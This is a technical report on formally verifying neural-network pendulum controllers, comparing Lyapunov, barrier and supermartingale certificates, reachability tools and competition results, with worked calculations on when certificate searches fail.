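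The method can also refute a certificate by finding a boundary state where g falls. This was useful in the tests, where 7 of the 24 trained networks were not valid certificates. For a system with a sine, an optimiser has to find such a state, because dReal, the solver that confirms valid certificates, allows a small numerical error. A possible violation reported by dReal therefore doesn't prove that the certificate is invalid.

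Checking a certificate takes much longer when the system has more states. A certificate with two layers of 96 units took 774 seconds to check on a system with two states and 19,686 seconds, about five and a half hours, on one with three. The 2023 method crashed on the three-state problem. Ren and colleagues describe their own method as consistently faster, but in one two-state test it took 205 seconds to refute the certificate, while the older method took 198 seconds and reached no conclusion.

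### Trapping the sine between two lines

Another line of work also uses a MILP solver, but verifies the true pendulum instead of the piecewise-linear model. Between 0.393 and 0.785 rad, that model replaces sin θ with 0.826θ + 0.058. On this range, the sine is never below that line and never above 0.826θ + 0.069. The solver is allowed to choose any value between the two lines, so its search covers the true pendulum as well as systems that differ from it. If the search finds no counterexample, the true pendulum has none. If it finds one, the counterexample may belong to one of the other systems, and the checker has to try again with narrower pieces.

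*Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* checks a policy and a Lyapunov function V one rectangular cell at a time. In each cell, the dynamics lie between two linear functions, and the solver looks for the largest increase in V over one step. The encoding of the networks is exact. Smaller cells need fewer binary variables because fewer ReLU units switch inside them.

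The paper also changes the search loop by training the policy and V together, whereas Lechner and colleagues retrain only the certificate. The program finds most counterexamples without the solver. It starts from random states, follows the gradient of V(x⁺) − V(x) uphill, and keeps the states where V rises. It runs the slow exact check only at the end of a round of training and adds any counterexamples to the next round. Joint training from random weights often failed, so the program first teaches the policy to copy a linear-quadratic regulator and then fits V to that policy.

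Some of the conditions need no check at all, because the structure of the network guarantees them. One of the designs is

V(x) = ½ |G(x) − G(0)|²

where G is a network that stretches the distance between any two states by a factor of at least μ and at most ν. V is then zero at upright and positive everywhere else whatever the weights are, and only the decrease remains to be proved. The two factors also limit the shape of the certified set. The worked ellipse, for instance, is about 3.5 times as long as it is wide, so a network of this kind could reproduce its V only if ν were at least 3.5 times μ. The price is a squared term in V, which turns the MILP into a mixed-integer quadratic program and generally makes it slower to solve.

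Once V is known to fall throughout a region, the paper sets the level of the certified set to the smallest value of V just outside that region. Any lower level gives a set that the closed loop cannot leave. For the worked pendulum with the angle limit of 0.5 rad, this rule gives 6.40, so the ellipse used above is practically the largest that this V can provide.

### Bounds computed on a graphics processor

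Other checkers don't use the MILP solver. The tutorial by Li and colleagues describes α,β-CROWN, a program that checks whether an expression is positive at every state in a box. It treats the policy, the dynamics and the certificate as one long calculation and works backwards from the result, replacing each nonlinear operation with a line known to lie above or below the true function. This produces a single linear function of θ and ω that is never above the original expression. A linear function on a box always reaches its minimum at a corner, so the minimum is easy to compute. If it is positive, the original expression is positive throughout the box.

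On a large box these lines can be far from a unit's true output. For example, when θ is within ±0.5 and ω within ±1.7, the input to the first ReLU unit of the two-unit policy ranges from −5.2 to 35.2. The upper line joins the ends of the ReLU curve over that range, and at zero input it lies 4.5 N·m above the unit's true output. If the program divides the box, most of the smaller boxes do not contain the switching line, and the formula is exact on those. The program keeps dividing any box that it cannot decide. Each bound takes about as much computation as a gradient, and a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of boxes at once.

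The method accepts only boxes, while invariants are usually curved. The smallest box around the worked ellipse reaches 0.5 rad and 1.70 rad/s, and at its corner the rod is moving outwards so fast that the next angle is 0.585 rad. A check that demanded a fall in V throughout the box, with every next state also inside it, would therefore fail, although the certificate is valid. Li and colleagues solve this by adding an alternative to the condition. For the worked pendulum, it would read as follows: at every state x in the box,

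either V(x) ≥ 6.4, or x⁺ is in the box and V(x⁺) ≤ 0.965 V(x)

At the corner V is 16.0, so the first alternative holds and the bad step does not matter.

The decrease in V vanishes near upright, which is a problem for this method too, so the tutorial's example code allows V(x⁺) to exceed its target by up to one millionth. For the worked ellipse, V still falls on every step near the boundary, so safety is unaffected. The rod still ends up within about 0.001 rad of upright, well inside the disc of radius 0.05 that some stability checks leave out.

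Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, apply similar bounds to a different kind of certificate. A control barrier function B shows that, from every state in S, some permitted torque keeps the system in S. It does not show that a particular trained policy chooses that torque, so in use it needs a safety filter to correct the policy. For the worked pendulum in continuous time, and with the constant that they use in their tests, the condition on S is

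(∂B/∂θ) ω + 9.81 (∂B/∂ω) sin θ + 15 |∂B/∂ω| + B ≥ 0

The term with 15 is the most the motor can do to raise B. The last term, B, allows B to fall while the state is well inside S, but not at the boundary, where B is zero.

This condition multiplies the slope of the network by the dynamics, so the checker has to bound the slopes as well as the values. It divides the state space into triangles, or their equivalents in higher dimensions, and computes linear bounds on each. If the bounds neither prove the condition on a triangle nor show that it fails there, the checker splits the triangle in two by dividing its longest edge.

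Vertovec and colleagues compared their method with dReal on identical networks. For one certificate with two layers of 64 units, their method took 1.7 seconds and dReal took 635 seconds. For another, their method took 5.8 seconds and dReal took 1,820 seconds. dReal also timed out on two certificates that their method verified in 25 and 145 seconds. They ran their method on an old consumer graphics card with 6 GB of memory, so its speed did not depend on expensive hardware.

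The next table collects some of these times.

| Checker | System | Certificate network | Time | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues | Two states, nonlinear | One layer of 32 | 3.9 s | Proved |
| Ren and colleagues | Two states, nonlinear | Two layers of 96 | 774 s | Refuted |
| Ren and colleagues | Three states, nonlinear | Two layers of 96 | 19,686 s | Proved |
| Vertovec and colleagues | "Barrier 2" benchmark | Two layers of 64 | 1.7 s | Proved |
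| Vertovec and colleagues | "Darboux" benchmark | Layers of 128, 256 and 128 | 145 s | Proved |
| Vertovec and colleagues | Cart-pole | Two layers of 64 | 2,147 s | Proved |

Neither paper tests a plain pendulum. Their times cover only the check of a finished certificate, whereas the 40 to 1,729 seconds reported by Lechner and colleagues include the search for one. The certificates also differ in kind, so the times cannot be used to calculate a speed-up for the pendulum. However, checkers can now handle certificates with more than 100 units, compared with 12 in the 2021 pendulum test. The cart-pole is the system in the table most similar to the pendulum, and it was by far the hardest case for Vertovec and colleagues. Its check examined just over three million regions, while their other benchmark with a control input needed 4,608.

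## Verifying a fixed time window or a randomly disturbed pendulum

The certificates so far prove that a pendulum without noise never enters the unsafe region. Researchers often study one of two variations on this problem. Some ask only whether the rod stays safe for a fixed number of steps, which a tool can check without a certificate by following the states forward. Others add random disturbances to the motion. Safety may then be impossible to guarantee, so they look for an upper bound on the probability of failure.

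### Pushing a set of states forward

To check a fixed window, a tool starts from the whole initial region and computes the set of states that the closed loop can reach after one step, then after two, and so on. The policy passes if none of these sets touches the unsafe region. The exact sets quickly become complicated, so most tools replace each one with a simpler set that contains it. If the simpler set misses the unsafe region, so does the exact set, but if it touches the unsafe region, the result is inconclusive.

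Take the linearised version of the worked pendulum with the policy u = −20θ − 6ω, starting within 0.1 rad and 0.2 rad/s of upright. The simplest larger set is a box, which records only the range of each state variable. If the box reaches a in angle and b in velocity on either side of zero, the next box reaches

a⁺ = a + 0.05b

b⁺ = 0.5095a + 0.7b

The true next velocity is −0.5095θ + 0.7ω, and the minus sign brings the rod back. It has no effect on the box, because the box extends equally far in both directions. As a result, the boxes grow by about 7 percent per step, although true deviations shrink by about 15 percent. The table shows the largest angle, in radians, under each calculation.

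| Step | True set | New box at every step | Torque bounded separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 5 | 0.107 | 0.149 | 0.304 |
| 7 | 0.094 | 0.171 | 0.599 |
| 10 | 0.071 | 0.209 | over 0.5 |
| 20 | 0.019 | 0.407 | over 0.5 |

The boxes pass 0.5 rad on step 24, after 1.2 seconds, although the ellipses in earlier sections prove that the rod never reaches that angle. This happens because the boxes include corner states, far out and still moving outwards, that the rod cannot reach.

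The last column comes from an even cruder method. It finds the range of torques the policy could produce anywhere in the box, then moves the pendulum under every torque in that range. The method therefore allows for the motor pushing a leaning rod further out, which the policy never does. Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues (2019), in *Verification of Closed-loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, warn that simply joining a tool for the physical system to a tool for the network causes "severe overestimation errors".

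Instability makes such errors worse because each step also enlarges the errors from earlier steps. With the motor off, a deviation in the unstable direction grows by 16 percent per step. If each step adds an over-estimate of 0.001 in that direction, the total after 20 steps is about 0.11. If deviations shrank by 15 percent per step instead, the total would stay below 0.007. When a policy leaves the upright position unstable, the computed sets grow however carefully the tool computes them, because the true set grows too.

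One remedy is to split the initial region and follow each part separately. Halving both ranges gives four boxes and delays the failure on step 24 by about ten steps. Another remedy is to use shapes that keep the link between angle and velocity, such as tilted polygons.

A tool can also compute several steps at once and draw a box only at the end. *Polyhedral Enclosures* (Akinwande, Sidrane and colleagues, 2025) calls this symbolic reachability, as opposed to concrete reachability, which draws a box after every step. On the linearised pendulum, ten steps computed together end in a box that reaches 0.071 rad and 0.146 rad/s. This box lies inside the initial region, so the next ten steps can reach only states that the first ten already covered. Since the angle never exceeds 0.115 rad during the first ten steps, the calculation proves safety for all time. Without such a return to the initial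 region, a fixed-window proof covers only the steps in its window.

### The exact computation of 2019

Sotoudeh and Thakur avoided over-estimates. Their policy is piecewise linear and their pendulum model is linear apart from a constant, so the set of reachable states is always a collection of polygons. At each step, their program cuts every polygon along the lines where the network's formula changes. It then applies each piece's formula to its corners, joins the new corners into a polygon and checks whether that polygon touches the unsafe region. The program can compute the network's pieces over the safe region once and reuse them at every step.

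They also shortened the verification by removing some initial states. If a state returns to the initial region after one step, whatever torque the network outputs, its later motion is the same as that of another initial state, so removing it cannot hide a violation.

The initial region was the box of ±0.35 in both variables, and leaving the box of ±0.5 counted as a failure. After about 30 minutes on 16 processor cores, the program found a violation at step 51. The same policy would have passed a 50-step check. Because the sets are exact, the violation is real for the model, not a product of over-estimation. However, it applies to the modified network, which has piecewise-linear units in place of smooth ones.

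For comparison, they ran Reluplex, the ReLU solver that Lechner and colleagues considered, which completed two steps in an hour. Reluplex had to start again for each number of steps, while the polygon method continued from the sets it had already computed. On two other systems, a quadcopter and a satellite, the polygon method reached 25 and 13 steps within the hour, against six and four for Reluplex. The polygon method is exact, but it was still slow in 2019 and limited to two state variables. Cutting polygons at every step can also multiply their number.

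### The competition task

Developers of verification tools compare their tools every year on a shared set of tasks, including the single pendulum from JuliaReach's benchmark described earlier. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives the results of the eighth edition, in which all four tools ran on the same server. In the pendulum task, the policy acts every 0.05 time units, and the angle must stay between 0 and 1 rad from step 10 to step 20.

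In the 2026 edition, the rod starts at an angle between 1.0 and 1.175 rad, with a velocity between 0 and 0.2. An older version allowed angles up to 1.2 rad. JuliaReach finds a violation from the far corner of that older region, within 0.01 time units of the moment the requirement begins, because the rod gets below 1 rad too late.

The same competition includes a double pendulum, which has two links, a motor at each joint and four states. The table gives the results for the single pendulum and for one of the two double-pendulum policies.

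| Tool | Single pendulum | Double pendulum, "less robust" policy |
|---|---|---|
| CROWN-Reach | Proved, 0.65 s | Proved, 67 s |
| CORA | Proved, 4.1 s | Inconclusive, 5.6 s |
| JuliaReach | Proved, 4.1 s | Proved, 825 s |
| immrax | Violated, 0.03 s | No result |

The three tools that proved the single-pendulum task all use sets more flexible than boxes. CROWN-Reach puts linear bounds on the network's output and combines them with polynomials that describe the motion in terms of the starting state. This preserves how the torque depends on the state that produced it. JuliaReach uses similar polynomials and splits the initial region into 12 boxes.

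The fourth tool, immrax, gave a different result because it checked a system in which the network updates the torque continuously instead of holding it for 0.05 time units. A simulation of this system from the upper corner of the initial region fails to get below 1 rad in time. Holding the torque probably helps because, as the rod swings back, the policy's output weakens but the motor keeps applying the earlier, stronger push until the next update. The task has very little margin, since the result can change with how the torque is updated or with a difference of 0.025 rad in the starting angle.

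The proof covers a short window. The full 20 steps correspond to 0.45 seconds on the worked pendulum, after adjusting for how fast each pendulum falls. Even with the motor off, a small deviation from upright would grow only about fourfold in that time, so a policy could meet the requirement and still let the rod fall soon afterwards.

Longer windows remain difficult to verify. The competition's cart-pole must settle within eight seconds and stay settled until ten seconds, with 500 control actions, one every 0.02 seconds. CORA proved this only after each range in the initial region was cut to 40 percent of its width, which leaves less than 3 percent of the original four-dimensional volume. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that the frequent control steps make the over-estimates worse.

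Training can also affect how quickly the sets grow. On a robot navigation task, CORA took 412 seconds for a policy trained in the ordinary way and 2.3 seconds for one with the same network size trained on whole sets of states.

Verification has become much faster since the first edition. In 2019, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues needed an average of 305 seconds to verify a cruise controller with five layers of 20 units. In the 2026 competition, CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach each verified a controller of that size, from the same initial region, in under four seconds. The tools and computers were different, so the speedup doesn't reflect better algorithms alone.

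### Polyhedral enclosures

Akinwande and colleagues' program, OvertPoly, also uses a MILP solver. It bounds each nonlinear function above and below with straight-line pieces, much like the method described earlier for the sine, and encodes the network exactly. The solver then finds the smallest and largest possible value of each state variable one step later, and these values form the next box.

OvertPoly was tested on a stepped version of the competition pendulum, with the older initial region up to 1.2 rad. It proved the property in 1.12 seconds, compared with 0.73 for an older MILP method called OVERTVerify and 0.71 for CORA. On the last step, OvertPoly's set had an area of 0.053, a third more than the initial region's 0.04. CORA's set had an area of about 1.8 at the lowest precision that still gave a proof. Drawing a box at every step was good enough for this task because the solver handles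 the policy and the pendulum together within each step.

The proof is hard to reconcile with JuliaReach's violation from the same region. Both results could be correct, since one model moves in steps and the other continuously. But Euler steps delay the effect of braking, so the rod should arrive later, which makes the task harder. The equation printed by Akinwande and colleagues also uses the angle where it should use its sine. If the program used that equation, gravity would be 29 percent too strong at 1.2 rad, which would also make the task harder. The printed model therefore doesn't explain why the wider region passes.

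On harder tasks, computing several steps at once becomes worthwhile but slow. For a 50-step car model, computed in blocks of ten steps, OvertPoly took a little over an hour and OVERTVerify about four and a half hours. On a six-state task, OVERTVerify exceeded the three-hour limit when it computed three steps together, while OvertPoly stayed under it even with 20. The time saving came with much larger sets.

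### Random kicks and supermartingales

Now suppose that every step adds an independent random kick, with mean zero, to the example pendulum's angular velocity. If no kick exceeds 0.03 rad/s, the larger ellipse from the previous section is still a positive invariant, and the rod is certain to stay safe. Gaussian kicks have no maximum size, so some sequence of them will knock the rod over, and the useful question is how likely that is.

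The usual certificate for this question is a supermartingale, a quantity that does not rise on average from one step to the next. For a function V of the state, the condition is

E[V(x⁺)] ≤ V(x)

where E is the average over the next kick, with the current state x held fixed. V must never be negative. Unlike a Lyapunov function, it may rise on individual steps.

Suppose V is at most α on the initial region and at least β on the unsafe region. Follow a run from any initial state and freeze it if it enters the unsafe region. The average of V over all possible runs starts at α or less and never rises. Let p be the probability that a run has entered the unsafe region by step k. Those runs contribute at least βp to the average, and the others cannot contribute less than zero. It follows that

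βp ≤ α, so p ≤ α/β

This is true for every k, so the chance of ever entering the unsafe region is at most α/β. To guarantee safety with 95 percent probability, V must be at least 20 times as large in the unsafe region as anywhere in the initial region.

We can try this with the function from the previous section,

V(θ, ω) = 26.67θ² + 3.14θω + 2.31ω²

V is at least 6.4 wherever the angle is 0.5 rad or more. On the initial region of ±0.1 rad and ±0.2 rad/s, V is at most 0.422, so the bound α/β is 6.6 percent. On the larger initial region that Sotoudeh and Thakur use, V reaches 3.93, and the bound rises to a nearly useless 61 percent.

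V must still satisfy the condition on its average, but it doesn't near upright. Kicks with standard deviation σ add 2.31σ² to the average of V(x⁺), because V curves upward and equal kicks in opposite directions therefore raise its average. Inside the ellipse, the policy lowers V by at least 0.96(θ² + ω²) per step. With σ = 0.05 rad/s, the kicks add 0.0058 per step, which exceeds this minimum decrease when the state is within about 0.08 of upright. No other function could give a useful bound for all time here, because Gaussian kicks will eventually drive the rod past 0.5 rad.

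One way round this is to limit the number of steps. If the average of V rises by at most c per step, the same argument shows that the chance of entering the unsafe region within N steps is at most

(α + Nc)/β

Mazouz and colleagues use a bound of this form, which is why their guarantee covers a fixed number of steps. In our example, the bound is 8.4 percent for 20 steps and 97 percent for 1,000. After about 52 seconds it exceeds 100 percent and no longer rules anything out.

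These figures greatly overstate the risk. Under the linearised equation, the kicks make the rod wobble with a standard deviation of about 0.02 rad, so the limit of 0.5 rad is more than 23 standard deviations away and the true chance of failure in the first minute is negligible. The bound is weak because this V rises too slowly towards the unsafe region. A neural network can represent a steeper function, which is one reason to search for a certificate by training.

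The other way is to apply the argument only until the rod reaches a goal, here the disc of radius 0.1 around upright. Outside the disc, V falls by at least 0.0038 per step on average while the rod stays in the ellipse. The bound α/β then applies until the rod reaches the goal, and V is never negative, so it can't keep falling forever. The rod therefore reaches the goal before the unsafe region with probability at least 93.4 percent, and a run takes at most about 110 steps on average to end one way or the other.

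### Certificates for the noisy pendulum

In a paper presented at the AAAI conference in 2025, Neustroev, Giacobbe and Lukina trained neural supermartingales for systems that move in continuous time. For the worked pendulum with continuous noise in the velocity, the condition becomes

(∂V/∂θ) ω + (∂V/∂ω)(9.81 sin θ + u) + ½σ² ∂²V/∂ω² ≤ 0

The first two terms give the rate at which V changes without noise. The third is the continuous version of the uphill effect, and σ now measures the strength of the noise per square root of a second. A solver can check this from the derivatives of V, without averaging over every possible kick. But V needs a second derivative, which a ReLU network lacks at its corners, so the certificate must use smooth units.

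Their noisy pendulum had a fixed policy, so they only had to learn the certificate. Kong and colleagues reused this policy in 2026 for the comparison mentioned earlier.

Simulation can estimate the same probability for one starting state with little computation. If 59 independent runs from that state all succeed, a tester can be 95 percent confident that the controller fails from there less than 5 percent of the time. A supermartingale bounds the probability for every state in the initial region, and the bound does not depend on which runs were sampled.

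A bound of this kind depends on an accurate description of the noise. The calculation for the worked pendulum assumes that the kicks average zero, so pushes to one side tend to cancel pushes to the other. A steady wind would violate this assumption. If every kick were 0.05 rad/s in the same direction, the policy would hold the rod at a lean of about 0.1 rad, nearly five times the typical wobble from random kicks of that size.

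## Unstable policies and failed certificate searches

A search for a certificate can fail because the policy has none or because the search missed one that exists. *Safety verification of Neural-Network-based controllers* (Jouret, Saoud and Olaru, 2023) makes this point about searches for neural barrier functions. Only some meanings of "unstable" rule out a certificate, though people commonly call a policy unstable after a failed search.

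### Four meanings of "unstable"

The word "unstable" can describe the pendulum alone, with the motor off. The pendulum is unstable in this sense whichever policy later controls the rod, so this use of the word gives no information about the policy.

"Unstable" can also describe the upright position as a rest point of the closed loop. The policy u = −20θ − 6ω makes this position stable, but a policy that responds too weakly to the lean leaves it unstable.

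Calling a policy unstable may instead mean that trajectories from neighbouring starts move apart, which can happen even when upright is stable. Suppose the pendulum in the worked example had a 6 N·m motor and used u = −20θ − 6ω, capped at ±6 N·m. A rod released at rest at 0.65 rad would return to upright, because gravity pulls it outwards with only 5.94 N·m. If it were released at rest at 0.67 rad, gravity would pull with 6.09 N·m, more than the motor can supply, and the rod would fall.

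Finally, "unstable" can mean that a run ends in the unsafe region. Whether a policy is unstable in this sense depends on where that region begins.

The table compares two policies on the worked pendulum, with its 15 N·m motor, for starts within 0.1 rad and 0.2 rad/s of upright.

| Question | u = −20θ − 6ω | u = −9θ − 6ω |
|---|---|---|
| Is the pendulum alone unstable? | Yes | Yes |
| Is upright unstable in the closed loop? | No | Yes |
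| Do some neighbouring starts end far apart? | No | Yes, 1.43 rad apart |
| Does any run pass 0.5 rad? | No | Yes |
| Does any run pass π/2 rad? | No | No |

### The unstable pendulum of 2021

Lechner and colleagues support their remark that the pendulum is highly unstable under a trained policy with a plot of the closed loop's motion. The plot uses the average value of each random weight, and its arrows are green or red depending on whether simulated runs suggest that the state is safe. It therefore supports the last of the four meanings, that runs from some states end in the unsafe region. It does not give the growth rate of small deviations from upright or compare neighbouring trajectories.

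Some red arrows would appear under any policy. In about 14 percent of the states that count as safe, the rod is at a large angle and already moving outwards so quickly that even full torque cannot stop it before the 0.9 rad limit. This figure is calculated in continuous time, with the missing time step restored to the equation. To judge the policy, we would need to know how many red arrows lie outside this region.

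The remark is also compatible with the proof in the same paper, because the starting states that lead to a fall can all lie outside the certified set.

When the controller's weights change at random from step to step, the upright position is usually not a rest point, because the torque there keeps changing. It makes sense to ask whether upright is a stable rest point only for a fixed set of weights, such as the averages in the plot.

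### A drift that a ten-second test misses

The policy u = −9θ − 6ω shows how an unstable rest point can escape notice. Near upright, one step of the worked pendulum is

θ⁺ = θ + 0.05ω

ω⁺ = 0.05 (9.81 − 9) θ + (1 − 0.05 × 6) ω = 0.0405θ + 0.7ω

The eigenvalues of this system are the factors by which deviations in two particular directions grow or shrink at each step. They solve

λ² − 1.7λ + 0.697975 = 0

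which gives λ = 1.0066 and λ = 0.6934. The larger one exceeds 1, so upright is unstable. However, a deviation takes ln 2/ln 1.0066 = 105 steps to double, or 5.3 s, which is 24 times as long as with the motor off.

If the rod starts at rest at 0.01 rad, it reaches only 0.036 rad after 200 steps, or ten seconds. Even from the worst corner of the initial region, where it starts at 0.1 rad and moves outwards at 0.2 rad/s, it reaches only about 0.41 rad in that time. A 200-step test that gives one point for each step within 0.5 rad would therefore give every run the maximum score. The rod passes 0.5 rad around step 250 when it starts from that corner, and around step 640 when it starts from 0.01 rad.

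The rod does not fall over, because the sine grows more slowly than the angle. It drifts out until gravity and the motor balance, which happens where

9.81 sin θ = 9θ, so θ = ±0.713 rad

At these angles the eigenvalues are 0.986 and 0.714, so both rest points are stable. The rod settles about 41 degrees from upright, where the motor holds it with a torque of 6.4 N·m. Among starting states with small θ and ω, only those on a curve close to ω = −6.13θ lead to upright. States on one side of the curve lead to 0.713 rad, and those on the other side lead to −0.713 rad.

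If the limit is 0.5 rad, this policy is unsafe, and shrinking the initial region does not help as long as it contains all states within some distance of upright. If the limit is π/2 rad, the policy is safe from small starts. We can prove this with a simple invariant. Let s = θ + ω/2, the angle that the rod would reach in half a second at its present speed. In these variables, one step of the true sine pendulum is

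θ⁺ = 0.9θ + 0.1s

s⁺ = 0.8s + 0.24525 sin θ − 0.025θ

If θ and s are both within ±0.75, they stay within ±0.75 at every later step. The next angle is a weighted average of θ and s, so it is within the same bounds. In the formula for the next s, the terms in θ contribute at most 0.1484 in magnitude and the rest at most 0.6, so the next s is at most 0.7484 in magnitude. This set of states contains the whole initial region, its angles stay well short of ±π/2, and the torque in it never exceeds 11.25 N·m. The pendulum is therefore safe for all time, although the upright position is unstable.

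### A controller whose plots looked right

*Physics-Informed Neural Network Policy Iteration* (2024) reports that its 50-unit pendulum controller also seemed to work at first but did not stabilise the rod, whereas the 100-unit controller did.

The method trains a network to estimate the total future cost V from each state, improves the controller using V, and repeats. For both network sizes, the plots of V seemed to converge after five rounds. But the torque depends on the slope of V, not its height. With the paper's pendulum and cost settings, the formula for the torque works out to

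u = −10 ∂V/∂ω

A slope error of 0.05 therefore changes the torque by 0.5 N·m, about as much as the largest torque gravity exerts on this small pendulum (0.49 N·m). The plots also showed V against the angle, but the torque depends on how V changes with velocity, so very different controllers could produce similar curves.

The paper is inconsistent about this result. Its comparison table includes a 50-unit controller from the same method and marks it as verified. The method draws some weights at random, so the table may describe a different run, but the paper does not explain the difference.

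For larger systems, the paper adds a term to the training loss that pushes the controller's slope at upright towards that of a stabilising linear controller, which in effect builds the eigenvalue check into the training. Reinforcement learning usually has no such term. The paper notes that most reinforcement-learning policies for the cart-pole keep rocking around upright, and that this counts as a success in tests because the rod stays within a given interval.

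### Which certificates can exist

If upright is unstable in the closed loop, it has no Lyapunov function, so a search for one will fail however large the network is and however long the search runs. Under the policy u = −9θ − 6ω, for example, some trajectory drifts away from upright and, traced backwards, gets as close to upright as we like. If a Lyapunov function V existed, it would decrease at every step forwards, so it would increase from a positive value at every step backwards. But V would also be continuous and zero at upright, so it would have to approach zero along the same backward trajectory, which is a contradiction.

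A safe positive invariant exists exactly when no run from the initial region takes the rod into the unsafe region. In that case, the set of all states those runs visit is a safe positive invariant, because each step from a visited state leads to another visited state, and none of them is unsafe. Any such invariant must contain every initial state and every state that follows, so it cannot exist if even one run reaches the unsafe region.

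A search over ellipses, or over networks with 12 hidden units, can fail even though an invariant exists, because the set of visited states may have a complicated shape. The search may also stop too early. Lechner and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot show that a policy is unsafe, and they suggest extending it to do so as future work. On their collision-avoidance task, only the bootstrapped searches succeeded, so the other failures probably came from the search rather than from unsafe policies. This isn't conclusive, because they appear to have trained separate policies for each setting.

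It is possible to get a definite negative answer for a single proposed set. Jouret and colleagues give an exact test for linear systems that move in continuous time under a ReLU controller. The proposed set must have flat sides, though it may have holes around unsafe regions. As in the boundary check described earlier, the motion must never point out of the set. Their program cuts each side wherever the network's formula changes. The motion follows one linear formula on each resulting piece, so checking the piece's corners is enough.

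A failed check rules out the set being tested as a certificate, but it does not show that the policy is unsafe. For example, the safe box in an earlier section fails the check at its corners even under a policy that an ellipse proves safe.

### What to do when a search fails

The steps below start with the cheapest checks and leave changes to the claim, and then to the policy, until the end.

1. Simulate from the counterexample, using the same model as the solver. If the simulation does not reproduce the violation, the cause may be rounding or an approximation, which the next section covers. If the run reaches the unsafe region, no safe invariant can contain that state, so the next question is whether any run from the initial region leads there. If one does, no certificate exists for this policy and initial region. If the run from the counterexample stays safe, as it does from the rod at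 rest in the earlier disc example, the candidate set probably has the wrong shape. A finite run cannot settle this, because the rod may still be drifting.

2. Compute the eigenvalues at the rest point. If they are all below 1 in size, upright is asymptotically stable. If one is above 1 in size, upright is unstable and the search for a Lyapunov function should stop, but an invariant may still exist. The largest eigenvalue λ also helps to decide how long to simulate, because a deviation takes about ln(d/δ)/ln λ steps to grow from δ to d. With λ = 1.0066, growth from 0.01 to 0.5 rad takes about 590 steps, and somewhat longer with the sine.

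3. Enlarge the certificate, for example by giving its network more units, or relax the conditions that it must satisfy. Neither change affects the policy or the claim. Two ways of relaxing the conditions appear below.

4. Shrink the initial region. This helps when only some of the starts are bad, such as those in one corner. The proof then covers fewer starts, so the report must state the new region.

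5. Retrain the policy. This comes last because it changes the system. Any stored pair of a state and its successor came from the old policy, so the program has to compute the successors again.

The eigenvalue check cannot determine stability when an eigenvalue is exactly 1. With u = −9.81θ − 6ω, for instance, the linearised pendulum neither returns to upright nor drifts away, but the sine pendulum slowly returns, taking about nine minutes to go from 0.1 to 0.05 rad. If a ReLU network has a unit that switches exactly at upright, checking the eigenvalues of one linear formula is also not enough, because several formulas meet there.

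The rod may also come to rest away from upright. Suppose a trained network outputs the torque −20θ − 6ω + 0.5, which is 0.5 N·m when the rod is upright and still. The rod then settles at 0.049 rad, almost three degrees from upright. A search for a Lyapunov function centred on upright must fail, but a search for one centred on the actual rest point could succeed.

Retraining can make a policy safe without making upright stable. With the policy u = −9θ − 6ω and an angle limit of 0.5 rad, raising the first weight from 9 to 9.5 is enough to keep the rod safe when it starts near upright. Upright remains unstable, but the rod comes to rest at ±0.44 rad. The set used earlier, with ±0.48 in place of ±0.75, is an invariant for the new policy. If the rod has to converge to upright, the weight must be at least 9.81.

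### Lyapunov functions that may rise for a few steps

A search may fail because V rises on some steps, even though it falls in the long run. The generalised Lyapunov functions that Long and colleagues use allow this. Write x₁, x₂ and so on for the states one step, two steps and so on after x. For some number of steps M, the condition is

(σ₁V(x₁) + σ₂V(x₂) + … + σ_M V(x_M))/M < V(x)

for every x other than the rest point. The weights σ must not be negative, and their average must be at least 1. The ordinary condition is the case M = 1. As before, V must be zero at the rest point and positive elsewhere.

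For an example, take the first Lyapunov function in this report and drop its middle term:

V(θ, ω) = 10.19θ² + ω²

On the linearised worked pendulum with u = −20θ − 6ω, this V is not an ordinary Lyapunov function, because it can rise in a single step. For example, it rises from 2.08 to 2.14 when the rod is at 0.45 rad and moving outwards at 0.13 rad/s. But from every state other than the rest point, V is at least 3.7 percent lower after five steps. V therefore meets the generalised condition with M = 5, σ₅ = 5 and the other weights zero, which proves that the upright position is asymptotically stable.

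The same system also has an ordinary Lyapunov function, the sum

W(x) = V(x) + V(x₁) + V(x₂) + V(x₃) + V(x₄)

At each step, the sum W gains V(x₅) and loses the larger V(x), so it decreases. Long and colleagues also show how to build an ordinary Lyapunov function from a generalised one. The relaxed condition therefore doesn't expand the set of policies that can be proved stable, and the drifting policy u = −9θ − 6ω has neither kind of function. The advantage of the relaxed condition is that a simpler V can satisfy it.

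This is useful for reinforcement learning, because training often produces a natural candidate for V, the value function. It estimates the total future cost from a state, with a cost t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is below 1. If J is the exact value function and ℓ is the cost of the current step, then J(x) = ℓ + γJ(x₁). Rearranging this shows that J falls on a step only if

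ℓ > (1 − γ) J(x)

With γ = 0.99, the current cost must exceed 1 percent of the discounted total. A policy may violate this condition on some steps and still bring the rod upright.

Long and colleagues illustrate the problem with the system x⁺ = 2x + u, with cost x² + u². The optimal policy for discount factor γ stabilises this system whenever γ is above 1/3. An existing method adds a quadratic correction to the value function and can prove stability only for γ above 0.809. A two-step condition lowers this limit to 0.623, and with more steps it approaches 1/3. Under every stable policy in this example, the state shrinks by a fixed factor at each step, so x² alone is an ordinary Lyapunov function and proves stability even for γ between 1/3 and 0.809, where the existing method fails.

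For the swing-up pendulum, they add a correction network to the trained value function and use another network to choose the weights σ at each state. Training penalises any sampled state where the weighted average is too high. They use M = 15 for the pendulum and 20 for the cart-pole, and say it is unclear how to find the smallest M that works. Formally verifying a learned policy, V and weights together is still difficult, so they fixed the weights in advance for the second pendulum, which they verified formally. The three-step version uses weights of 0.3, 1.5 and 1.2, so the two later steps count for more than the first. Verification takes longer because the verifier has to bound every intermediate state.

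Under the relaxed condition, the set where V is below some level may no longer be invariant, which is a serious drawback for safety. The ellipse V ≤ 2.5475 contains no angle beyond 0.5 rad. A rod at 0.499 rad, moving outwards at 0.03 rad/s, starts inside it but is at 0.5005 rad one step later. V proves that this rod eventually settles upright, but not that it stays out of the unsafe region.

### Barrier conditions over several steps

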